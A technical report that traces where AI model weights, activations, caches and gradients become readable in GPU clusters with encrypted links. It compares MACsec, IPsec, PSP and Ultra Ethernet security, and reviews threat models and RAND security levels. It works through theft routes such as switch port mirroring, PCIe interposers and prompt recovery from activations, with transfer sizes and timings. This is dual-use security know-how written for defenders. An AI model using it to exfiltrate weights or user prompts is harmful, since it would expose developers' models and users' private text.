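# Where Model Weights and Activations Stay Readable in GPU Clusters with Encrypted Links

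## What link encryption protects in a GPU cluster

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that train or run an AI model together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, do most of the arithmetic. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so they are split across many GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over cables, circuit boards and switches.

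The simplest way for operators to encrypt that traffic is link encryption, which covers one cable between two directly connected devices. A thief who taps the cable records only encrypted data, but inside the device at either end the data is plaintext again, meaning unencrypted and readable. Even with every cable encrypted, a cluster still has many plaintext exposure points, which are places where the model's data exists in plaintext, however briefly.

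### The data worth stealing

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND, a US research organisation, describes their theft as direct access to the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because they embody the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights can also reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. Weights can be copied quickly. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A network port running at 800 gigabits per second can carry them in about eight seconds.

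Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes from a particular input. Each layer turns one set of activations into the next, so when a model's layers are split between GPUs, activations must pass from one GPU to another. The user's text can be recovered from these activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a standard language model. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It needs the model's weights and the activations at one layer for every position in the text. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through a copy of the model until one reproduces the recorded activations, then keeps that token and repeats the process for the next.

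The proof does not cover quantised models, whose numbers are rounded to a few bits. But when Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested quantisation and three other defences against their own attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, none fully prevented recovery of the input. One attack used the model's weights to reconstruct a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. In another attack, which did not use the weights, they trained a separate model to translate activations into text, using activations gathered by running their own prompts through the target. This attack scored 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens.

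The KV cache stores the "keys" and "values" that a model computes for each token during attention, the step that relates the token to the ones before it. Servers keep them to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache often runs to gigabytes, outlasts the step that created it and may move between servers. According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), operators almost always process, send and store it in plaintext because encrypting it would add too much delay. Luo and colleagues recovered prompts from the cache by guessing tokens and comparing the results with the cached data, much as SIPIT does. This attack does not require the model's matrices to be invertible. A purely algebraic attack multiplies the cached values by the inverse of those matrices, so it fails on most current models, where the matrices are not square and have no unique inverse.

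Gradients exist only during training. A gradient gives, for each weight, the change that would reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. GPUs that work on different examples add their gradients together at every step. *Gradient inversion* is the attempt to recover the examples from the gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes the usual attacker, who intercepts the traffic, knows the model's architecture and weights, and searches for a batch of text that would produce the same gradients. Adding many examples together makes the search harder, but *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text from gradients that combined 128 examples. Large training runs use much bigger batches, and it is an open question whether the method would work on gradients combined across a whole batch. However, the gradients that leave a single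 GPU before the addition cover only that GPU's share of the batch.

Most of these attacks need the weights, so someone who steals them can also recover text from recorded activations, caches and gradients. If a service runs a published model, attackers already have the weights.

### One server and the networks around it

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is an example of the servers that hold this data. NVIDIA lists eight GPUs, two Intel CPUs and 2 terabytes of host memory, the ordinary DRAM attached to the CPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM inside the GPU package that hold weights and activations during computation. PCIe, the standard connection between processors and add-in cards, links the CPUs, GPUs and network cards. NVLink, NVIDIA's own GPU-to-GPU connection, runs through switch chips in the same box and lets the GPUs exchange data without involving a CPU.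 Eight network cards connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe, and each sends data to other servers at 800 gigabits per second.

The server also contains a much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC has its own network port and lets technicians switch the server on, update its firmware and repair it remotely.

A cluster of such servers has three networks to consider, and encrypting one of them does nothing for the other two.

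NVLink is the innermost. It joins the GPUs of one server or, in some designs, of a whole rack.

InfiniBand or Ethernet connects the GPU servers to one another. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a cluster of 512 DGX B300 servers with two layers of switches, in which the servers plug into "leaf" switches and "spine" switches connect the leaves. Some packets pass through a single leaf switch, while others go up through a spine switch and down to another leaf. A separate, similar high-speed network connects the servers to storage.

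The management network has two parts. In-band management carries software installation, job scheduling and general data movement, and ordinary users can reach it. Out-of-band management connects the BMCs and the control ports of switches, storage and power equipment. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes it as the network for devices that operators should physically isolate from users. Weights don't need to travel over the out-of-band network, but defenders still need to account for it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper on confidential computing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that a technician logged in to a BMC can normally obtain "full system access to everything in the node", so an attacker with that login doesn't need to tap a cable.

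### How AES-GCM protects a message

Nearly all of these connections use the same cipher, AES-GCM, when operators encrypt them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* names it as the cipher in both MACsec, the IEEE 802.1AE standard for encrypting Ethernet frames, and IPsec, which encrypts internet packets. NVIDIA's GPUs use it too. AES scrambles a small block of data under a secret key, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies AES to messages of any ordinary length. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), written for NIST, the US standards agency, specifies GCM as a form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and exposes any tampering with it.

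The sender and receiver first share a key, often 256 bits long. For each message, the sender chooses an initialisation vector (IV), a value it has never used with that key, typically a 96-bit counter. AES generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and the IV. The sender combines this stream with the plaintext by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips a plaintext bit wherever the stream has a 1, to produce the ciphertext. The sender then computes a tag over the ciphertext and any header that has to stay readable. The tag is a short check value that only a holder of the key can produce. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. If they match, it applies the same stream to recover the plaintext. When both ends keep count, the receiver also rejects an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again, because the receiver's counter has moved on.

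The IV must never repeat under one key. Suppose a sender encrypts two plaintexts, P₁ and P₂, with the same stream S:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If GCM encrypts two messages with the same key and IV, an eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertexts to cancel the keystream and learn exactly where the two plaintexts differ. According to NIST (2023), GCM's security depends strongly on never repeating an IV and on the length of the authentication tag. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) describes a revision of the standard that will drop tags shorter than 96 bits.

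AES-GCM hardware is fast enough to encrypt terabits per second, so in a cluster, which devices hold the keys matters more than encryption speed.

### Link encryption and end-to-end encryption

A packet of activations that travels from server A to server B through two switches crosses three cables: one from A's network card to the first switch, one between the switches, and one from the second switch to B's network card.

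With link encryption, each cable has its own key. A's network card encrypts the packet. The first switch decrypts it, reads the address, picks an outgoing port and encrypts the packet again under the next cable's key. The second switch does the same, and B's card performs the last decryption. This protects the activations from a tap on any of the cables, but they exist in plaintext inside both switches. The Open University's networking course lists this exposure as a disadvantage of link encryption, whose value therefore depends on how secure the devices along the path are. MACsec normally works this way, hop by hop.

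With end-to-end encryption, A's card encrypts the activations once, B's card decrypts them once, and neither switch has the key. The address has to stay readable so that the switches can deliver the packet. NIST specifies in its glossary entry for *end-to-end encryption* that "routing information remains visible". IPsec can work like this between servers, and so can the security layer of Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks first released in June 2025. In Ultra Ethernet, the network cards encrypt the data and the switches don't need to be involved, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

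| Where the packet is | Link encryption | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| On any of the three cables | Activations hidden, final address usually hidden too | Activations hidden, address readable |
| Inside either switch | Activations and address readable | Activations hidden, address readable |
| Inside A's or B's network card | Activations readable | Activations readable |

End-to-end encryption is clearly better than link encryption against an attacker who controls a switch. It reveals slightly more to someone tapping a cable, who can see which servers exchange data and how much. An operator concerned about both attacks can run end-to-end encryption inside link encryption.

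The bottom row of the table matters because encryption in these network protocols usually ends at the network card. It does not cover the PCIe connection between the card and the GPU.

### Where encryption has to stop

A switch can forward a packet that it cannot read because forwarding requires only the address. But some switches also compute on the contents of packets. During training, the GPUs perform an operation called all-reduce, which adds up one array from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. Switches that support in-network reduction (NVIDIA's version is called SHARP) can do this addition themselves, but they need the unencrypted numbers to do it.

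A device can carry data under ordinary encryption without decrypting it, but it needs the decrypted data to read, add or multiply it. Suppose a switch has to add 5 and 3, which have been encrypted by exclusive-or with 6 and 1 respectively. The ciphertexts are 3 and 2, which the switch adds to get 5. Undoing the first exclusive-or, the second or both turns that 5 into 3, 4 or 2, but the correct sum is 8. GPUs have the same problem on a far larger scale because they multiply weights by activations, and scrambled inputs would produce scrambled outputs. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Luo and colleagues judge it far too slow for running language models at the speed that services require.

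Confidential computing aims to protect data inside the devices that compute on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines it as computation in a "hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment", and Nertney and Mandakolathur adopt this definition for NVIDIA's GPUs. A trusted execution environment is a part of the machine that the hardware closes to all other software, including the machine owner's. "Attested" means that the device signs a report of its identity, firmware and settings, which a remote customer can check before sending anything secret. The processor still works on plaintext, but the hardware restricts access to it and encrypts data that leaves the protected area. Intel and AMD processors do this for virtual machines, and NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation. NVIDIA designed the GPU protection to withstand hostile software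 and "basic physical attacks", such as a recording device placed on the PCIe bus, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope.

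## Tracing where weights and activations become readable, and to whom

To find where data is readable in a cluster, an operator can follow each kind of data from its source to its destination and list every device and memory it enters. For each cipher on the route, the operator marks which device encrypts and which one decrypts. The cipher protects the data on the connections between those two devices and in any device or memory along the way, but both of the devices themselves handle the plaintext. With link encryption, the two devices are always adjacent, so only the data on the cable between them is protected.

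Product labels can obscure where data is unencrypted between one cipher and the next. For example, "encrypted storage" may use self-encrypting drives, which decrypt files inside the drive and send plaintext to the storage server.

At each point where the data is exposed, the operator should record how long it stays, how much is present at any moment, and how much passes through in total. The total matters because a switch may hold each packet for only a microsecond, but an intruder who copies every packet gets the whole file.

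This section's example model has 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each. They fill 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so 8,192 numbers represent each token between layers.

### A weight file on its way to the GPUs

Suppose the storage drives encrypt their contents, the storage network uses link encryption and the servers do not use confidential computing. The weight file then makes these stops:

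| Stop | Readable? | How long the data stays | How much is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Not to someone who steals the drive | Months | 140 GB |
| Storage server's memory | Yes | Minutes, or longer if the server caches the file | Up to 140 GB |
| Storage switches | Yes | Microseconds per packet | A few packets at once, up to 140 GB in total |
| GPU server's network card | Yes | Microseconds per packet | A few packets at once, up to 140 GB in total |
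| Host memory | Yes | Seconds, or days if the operating system caches the file | Up to 140 GB |
| HBM | Yes | As long as the service runs | 17.5 GB per GPU |

The PCIe connections on either side of host memory are not encrypted, and the weights cross them when a model loads. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory, measured a peak of 6 gigabytes per second during loading. At that speed, one GPU's 17.5 gigabytes of weights would take about three seconds. The weights then stay in HBM, so an attacker has to be recording the PCIe bus when the service starts. An attacker who misses the start but can force a restart can record them then.

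Operators can close most of these gaps by encrypting the file before it reaches storage and decrypting it only inside the GPU. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, requires such a path. Under the standard, the GPU must cut off the host's access to GPU memory before it decrypts incoming data, and it must finish encrypting outgoing data before it restores that access.

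### Activations shared among eight GPUs

When eight GPUs split every layer between them, an arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU multiplies the activations by its own slice of the weights. The result is an array of 8,192 partial sums for each token. The GPUs need the totals before they can continue, so they run an all-reduce. A standard layer needs two, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each token, every GPU therefore puts in

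8,192 numbers × 2 bytes × 2 all-reduces × 80 layers = 2,621,440 bytes,

or about 2.6 megabytes. The 4,112-token medical prompt that Dong and colleagues reconstructed would produce 10.8 gigabytes of this traffic from each GPU. However, the attacks that recover text from activations can work from a single layer, and one layer's activations for that prompt fill only 67 megabytes.

Inside one server, the arrays travel from HBM through the NVLink switches to the other GPUs' HBM, without passing through host memory or the network cards. If the model spans several servers, some arrays also cross the cards, cables and switches of the cluster network. Operators can reduce this traffic by giving each server a block of whole layers (pipeline parallelism). Then only 16 kilobytes per token cross each boundary between blocks, but that is still a complete set of activations for the layer at the boundary.

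During inference, a GPU overwrites most activations within milliseconds. In training, it may keep them for seconds, until it has computed the gradients. The KV cache can stay in HBM for an entire conversation. It takes about 0.33 megabytes per token if the example model stores keys and values as Llama 3 70B does.

### Training can send the weights across the network at every step

In the simplest form of data-parallel training, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs exchange gradients but not weights. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up another 140 gigabytes per copy of the model.

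The example model is too large for this. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to change each weight. This comes to 1.12 terabytes, and a B300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Developers therefore shard the model, which means that each GPU permanently stores only a fraction of it. Two widely used methods are PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) and stage 3 of ZeRO, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. They run each training step as follows:

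1. Before computing a layer, the GPUs send one another their shards of its weights. Every GPU now has the full layer, about 1.75 gigabytes in the example.
2. Each GPU computes the layer for its own examples and discards the shards it borrowed.
3. On the way back through the layers, the GPUs gather the weights again to compute the gradients.
4. The GPUs add up their gradients, and each keeps the total for its own shard only.
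5. Each GPU updates its shard of the weights.

With *N* GPUs, each one receives 140 × (*N* − 1)/*N* gigabytes of weights per gathering pass. With 64 GPUs, each receives about 138 gigabytes twice per step, and the gradients add as much again. The whole model crosses the network at every step, so someone who records this traffic doesn't need to find the weight file.

A tap on a single cable would capture roughly an eighth of the weights per pass, because communication software usually spreads a server's traffic over its eight network cards. An intruder on a switch sees the share carried by all the cards connected to it.

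Jain and colleagues consider training less exposed than inference because the weights keep changing and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. Tight management helps, but the constant change protects very little, since a copy captured near the end of training is almost as good as the finished model.

An operator can keep the weights off the cluster network by sharding the model only within each server. The example needs 1.12 terabytes plus room for activations, and a DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of HBM, so it may fit in one server. The weights then travel over NVLink, and only gradients pass between servers. If the operator instead runs ZeRO's stage 1 or 2 across servers, each GPU keeps a full copy of the weights, but the GPUs still send one another the updated weights over the cluster network once per step.

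How much a gradient reveals also depends on where the attacker reads it. In a ring all-reduce, a common way to sum gradients across GPUs, each GPU passes partial totals to its neighbour, so most of the data on any one cable already combines several GPUs' gradients. If a switch does the addition, it receives each GPU's gradients separately.

### A checkpoint on its way out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state that lets a run restart after a failure. It usually contains the optimiser's twelve bytes per weight, which include a 32-bit copy of the weight. In the example, the checkpoint takes up 840 gigabytes and holds the entire model at higher precision than the 16-bit file.

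The checkpoint takes the weight file's route in reverse. To avoid making the GPUs wait for the drives, training software often copies the checkpoint to host memory and writes it to storage in the background. It may therefore sit in host memory for minutes, several times a day, and then on drives for months. The trace also has to cover copies outside the training cluster. Developers copy weights from finished checkpoints to other clusters for testing and serving, and *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

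Large models take longer to steal when transfer speeds are limited. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where hardware limits how fast data can leave. At 10 kilobytes per second, transferring 140 gigabytes would take 162 days. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible, and speculatively suggest carrying gradients between sites on physical media once a day instead.

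### Seven attacker positions

Which exposed stops an attacker can reach depends on the attacker's position, meaning the place and level of access from which they work. The table describes seven positions. Its rankings of costs and chances of detection are rough because both vary with a site's guards, logs and staff.

| Position | Access | Cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable tap | Copies the signals on one network cable | Moderate: entry to the building and a receiver fast enough for the link | Moderate during installation, low afterwards |
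| Administrator or intruder on a switch | Runs commands or altered firmware on the switch and can copy traffic to another port | Low for an administrator, moderate for an outsider | Moderate: copying changes the settings and adds traffic |
| Host root or hypervisor | Controls the server's operating system, or the software that runs its virtual machines | Low for the operator's staff, moderate for an outsider | Moderate, but the attacker may be able to edit the logs |
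| Another tenant | Rents a virtual machine or GPU on the same infrastructure | Low to get in, high if the attack needs a new flaw | Low to moderate |
| Management controller | Uses the BMC's remote console, power control and firmware updates | Low with a stolen login | Low: software on the host may not see it |
| Technician with an interposer | Puts a recording device between a card or memory module and its socket | Moderate: equipment and time alone with an open server | High during installation, low afterwards |
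| Chip laboratory | Takes a GPU away, opens its package and probes the inside | Very high | High if the operator tracks every GPU |

An attacker in one of these positions can use it to reach another. A stolen BMC login can give them control of the host, and a technician who can install an interposer can probably tap a cable too.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe PCIe analysers, interposers that record everything on the bus, as common equipment for testing new chips. Capturing a model this way still takes some skill. Jain and colleagues simulated the recording in software because a real one needed custom hardware. They also note that passive recording leaves no trace in the system's logs, so the defender's best chance is to catch someone installing the interposer.

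HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a chip laboratory cannot recover weights from a GPU that a thief has unplugged and carried away. The laboratory would have to probe a running chip or extract something permanent, such as the GPU's identity key, which the manufacturer burns into the silicon. Anyone who extracted that key might be able to build a fake GPU that passes attestation.

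In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. This should make it easier to break into switches, hosts and management controllers over a network. AI is likely to be less help in getting past a guard and opening a server.

### What published threat models rule out

NVIDIA's threat model for its confidential-computing GPU modes, which defines the attackers they should withstand, covers hostile software and basic but not sophisticated physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat the hypervisor as potentially hostile and include interposers on the CPU's memory and the PCIe bus. The modes should also block replayed data and attempts to reinstall old, flawed software, and an attacker on the BMC should see only anonymous information about the card's health. The model excludes denial of service, such as cutting the power.

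Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University (2026) start from similar assumptions in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* but describe the attacker more fully. Their attacker may control the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and attached devices, and may also change the GPU's firmware, move the GPU from one confidential virtual machine to another or pull it out of its slot. They exclude opening the package to probe HBM, arguing that modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They also warn that anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection, because that machine holds the data and has full authority to configure the GPU.

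*CloakLM* makes almost the opposite assumption about the host. Jain and colleagues trust its operating system, hypervisor and drivers, and place the attacker on another tenant's machine, on another tenant's GPU or on the PCIe bus. This suits a company that runs its own software on rented hardware, if it also trusts the cloud provider's hypervisor. However, the boundary between the trusted host and the attacker is hard to maintain, because one of the attacks they include reads GPU memory using modified drivers or malicious operating-system functions, which many readers would call a compromised host. They also consider an attacker who reads HBM directly, but they aim only to make what that attacker finds harder to use.

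None of the three models specifically covers an intruder on an Ethernet or InfiniBand switch. Jain and colleagues point out that confidential computing does not encrypt traffic between racks on those networks. A customer could buy servers with every confidential-computing feature enabled and still send readable gradients through a switch that someone else controls.

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, while the equivalent mode for Blackwell encrypts it. An operator should therefore check which GPU generation and mode a vendor's threat model describes before relying on it.

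### RAND's security levels and later work on SL5

RAND's framework grades defences by how capable an attacker they can stop. Its 2024 report on securing model weights examined 38 distinct ways to steal them and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five security levels:

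- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who attack whatever target is convenient.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to algorithmic insights, defining 44 attack vectors and five levels for them. Encryption in the cluster protects these insights less, because some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

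An operator needs both the levels, which rank attackers by their resources, and the seven positions, which describe where an attacker works. Even an amateur can rent a virtual machine next to the target. A technician with an interposer is an insider, whom SL3 should stop, but the technician may also be working for a foreign intelligence service with far better equipment. Attacks from a chip laboratory matter mainly at SL4 and SL5.

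Leading AI companies are still some way from the top of the RAND scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced government-backed hackers.

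The draft SL5 standard would require them to go much further. It assumes a typical attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption on the connections between AI chips, as well as end-to-end encryption that keeps data from the host. They also require tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the parts of the chip that do the computing. One possible response to tampering is to erase the data.

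Current GPUs do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The second objection is too broad, since NVIDIA's threat model covers interposers, but it is right about attacks that require a chip laboratory. The task force behind the standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that new security features in chips take years to develop. The draft standard also relies on the building to keep attackers away from the hardware. The systems that process the most sensitive models would sit in shielded racks, and even staff with the highest clearance would have to work in pairs.

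## Switches: what MACsec leaves readable and what end-to-end encryption changes

An intruder who controls a MACsec switch can read the packets it routes. How much they can steal depends mainly on whether they can copy the traffic continuously.

### One frame through a MACsec switch

Ethernet wraps each packet in a frame for the trip over one cable. The frame begins with the hardware addresses (MAC addresses) of the sender and receiver. According to Nokia, which makes network equipment, MACsec leaves these addresses readable but encrypts the packet, including the IP address of the server it is ultimately meant for.

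In a switch that routes by IP address, the frame goes through six steps:

1. The frame arrives. A transceiver turns pulses of light into electrical signals, and the port recovers the bits.
2. The port reads the MACsec header, which holds a packet number and identifies the key. It checks the authentication tag, discards the frame if the tag is wrong or the packet number is too old, and decrypts the rest.
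3. The switching chip looks up the packet's IP address in a table and picks an output port.
4. The chip writes the packet in plaintext to its buffer, a memory that the ports share.
5. A short record pointing to the packet joins the output port's queue, and the packet waits in the buffer for its turn.
6. The output port puts on the MAC addresses for the next cable, encrypts the packet under that cable's key and sends it.

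The packet is readable from step 2 to step 6, which takes around a microsecond in a quiet switch and longer when packets queue.

On switches from Extreme Networks, administrators give the ports at both ends of a cable the same secret, and each port blocks all traffic until the two ends have authenticated each other. The devices must replace their working keys before the packet numbers run out, because MACsec builds each IV from the packet number. At 800 gigabits per second, 4-kilobyte packets would use up the original 32-bit numbers in about three minutes. Newer versions of MACsec use 64-bit numbers.

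A switch that forwards by MAC address alone doesn't need to decrypt anything, so two devices can run MACsec straight through it. But large GPU clusters usually route by IP address, so the encryption has to end at every router, as Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues (2026) explain in *MACsec Enhanced*. They propose changing the standard so that MACsec hardware can encrypt a packet's contents and leave its IP header readable. One difficulty is that routers spread traffic over several ports, each with its own encryption engine, and two engines that share a key repeat an IV if they use the same packet number. The proposed encryption also runs only from the first router to the last. In a GPU cluster those are the leaf switches, which would still handle plaintext unless the network cards adopted the scheme too.

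### Where the cipher hardware sits

The switch's circuit board may also carry plaintext, depending on which chip does the encryption. If the switching chip encrypts, the copper traces between the port and that chip carry only ciphertext, but if a separate port chip encrypts, the traces from it to the switching chip carry plaintext. For long links between data centres, Semiconductor Engineering reports a trend towards putting MACsec inside the optical transceiver module. In that design, plaintext also crosses the connector where the module plugs into the switch.

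Recording from these traces is difficult because the attacker has to open the switch and attach probes without disturbing very fast signals. A port also splits its data among several lanes. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list added support for lanes of 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, an 800-gigabit port needs four lanes in each direction, and an attacker would have to record all four to get whole packets.

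Bidgoli and colleagues observe that manufacturers increasingly build MACsec into the chip that forwards the packets. This protects the circuit-board traces from a technician with a probe, but it does not stop an intruder who controls the switch's software, because the buffer still holds plaintext.

### A snapshot of the buffer and a continuous copy

Suppose a switch can forward 51.2 terabits per second and has a 100-megabyte buffer. At full speed, the buffer holds

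100 megabytes × 8 ÷ 51.2 terabits per second ≈ 16 microseconds

of traffic from all the ports together. A snapshot of a full buffer would give an attacker at most 0.07% of the example model's 140 gigabytes.

Activations are smaller. The 67 megabytes that one layer produces for the 4,112-token medical prompt would fit in the buffer. But the attacker would have to freeze the buffer at the microsecond when it held the whole prompt's activations, and would probably need debugging access to the chip.

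Copying traffic continuously is much easier because switches have a built-in function for it. Network engineers diagnose faults with port mirroring, in which the switch sends a second copy of a port's packets to another port. It makes the copy after decryption, so MACsec on the original cable doesn't protect it. A mirror running at 400 gigabits per second could carry the example model's weights in

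140 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 2.8 seconds.

This is a minimum, since the mirror cannot copy weights faster than they pass through the switch. The example switch has enough bandwidth for 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second, but one mirror port can carry the traffic of only one of them in one direction, and the switch drops whatever doesn't fit. But during sharded training the weights cross the network at every step, so an attacker can collect them from one port after another. The pieces would come from slightly different steps, but the assembled model would probably still work.

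The attacker also needs somewhere to send the data. They might use a server they control on the same switch, or wrap the copies in new packets and route them elsewhere. A single large server can hold 140 gigabytes in memory. Sending that much out of the building at 10 gigabits per second would take just under two minutes, so limiting outgoing traffic still helps after a switch is compromised.

### How many switches handle the data

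In a two-tier network of leaf and spine switches, a packet passes through one switch or three. A three-tier network adds core switches above the spines, and its longest normal route passes through five switches: leaf, spine, core, spine and leaf.

Parts of the same transfer may pass through more switches than this. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) describes spraying, in which the sender can vary the route from one packet to the next. If a transfer is spread evenly over 16 spines, each spine carries a sixteenth of it, but the leaf connected to the sending card carries all of it, which makes leaf switches more valuable targets. In clusters that connect a server's eight cards to eight different leaves, though, an intruder on one leaf would see only about an eighth of that server's traffic.

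### Attackers have already used routers to copy traffic

In August 2025, US agencies and partners from twelve other countries described a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against telecommunications companies and other networks. The campaign overlaps with the activity known as Salt Typhoon. According to *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), the intruders turned on traffic mirroring on some compromised devices and recorded packets from specific internet providers' customers.

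The advisory details one case, in which the intruders used a Cisco router's own capture tool to record traffic on port 49 to a file, then copied the file to another server. Port 49 carries TACACS+, a protocol that checks network administrators' logins, so the agencies think the intruders were probably after passwords. At least one router stored the secret that protects this traffic in an easily reversible form. The defenders stopped the intruders before they could go further on that network.

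In a separate investigation, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found that Salt Typhoon had kept access to one victim for more than three years. With a custom tool called JumbledPath, the intruders could start a packet capture on a remote device through a chain of other machines and try to clear the logs along that chain.

The two investigations differ on how the intruders got in. Cisco Talos found that they used stolen logins in every case but one, in which they had probably exploited a flaw from 2018. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the intruders had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, including a 2023 login bypass. Cisco Talos had found no evidence that the group used that bypass. Neither Cisco Talos nor the agencies found the intruders using previously unknown flaws, so a similar attack on a cluster might need only a stolen password or an unpatched switch.

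Neither investigation involved a GPU cluster or stolen model weights, and the recorded logins would have been far smaller than a weight file. A router's built-in capture tool could not easily record 140 gigabytes, but port mirroring on a modern switch copies traffic at full hardware speed.

The agencies advise operators to compare each device's settings with the approved version, check its firmware and raise an alert when anyone starts a capture or mirroring session. The alerts and logs should go to another machine because the intruders often deleted local ones. These measures can catch an attacker, but an administrator with permission to mirror traffic can still read it.

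### MACsec, end-to-end encryption or both

The main options for end-to-end encryption are IPsec, PSP (an open protocol from Google) and the transport security sublayer (TSS) of Ultra Ethernet. All three can use AES-GCM, but they manage keys differently.

| Option | Where the data is decrypted | Who holds the keys | What a cable tap reveals | What an intruder on a switch can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
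| MACsec alone | Every routing switch and the receiving card | The two devices on each cable | MAC addresses, sizes, timing | Everything |
| IPsec | The receiving card or host | The two endpoints | IP addresses, sizes, timing | The same as a cable tap |
| PSP | The receiving card | The two endpoints, with separate keys for each connection | IP addresses, sizes, timing and possibly some transport headers | The same as a cable tap |
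| TSS | The receiving card | Every member of a group, and the group's key manager | IP addresses, load-balancing values, sizes, timing and possibly some transport headers | The same as a cable tap |
| End-to-end encryption inside MACsec | The receiving card, after each switch removes the outer MACsec layer | Switches hold only the MACsec keys | MAC addresses, sizes, timing | The same as with end-to-end encryption alone |

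IPsec is the most established end-to-end option, but it normally needs separate keys for each pair of endpoints. The 512-server cluster described earlier has 4,096 network cards for GPU traffic. If every card exchanged data with every other, each would need 4,095 keys for sending and 4,095 for receiving. The IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that storing a separate key for each data flow can strain a device's memory.

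PSP reduces this burden by letting the receiving card calculate a connection's key when it needs it, by combining a master key with a number in each incoming packet. The card can therefore serve a very large number of connections without storing a key for each.

TSS instead gives one key to every member of a "secure domain", a group of network endpoints that might run a single training job. Members can encrypt with this key directly or use it to derive a separate key for each sender. Either way, anyone who steals the domain key can read the whole group's traffic, including traffic copied from a distant switch. Operators can limit the damage by giving each job its own domain.

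The group also has to change keys often. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles* puts the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 800 gigabits per second would reach the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes. TSS can derive new keys automatically as the packet count rises.

TSS treats switches as untrusted, but they still need to manage congestion. A switch may mark a packet to signal congestion, or trim it by cutting off its contents and forwarding only the headers. TSS cannot authenticate these changes, because the switch doesn't have the key. A hostile switch can therefore slow, trim or drop packets, but it can't read their contents or forge new ones.

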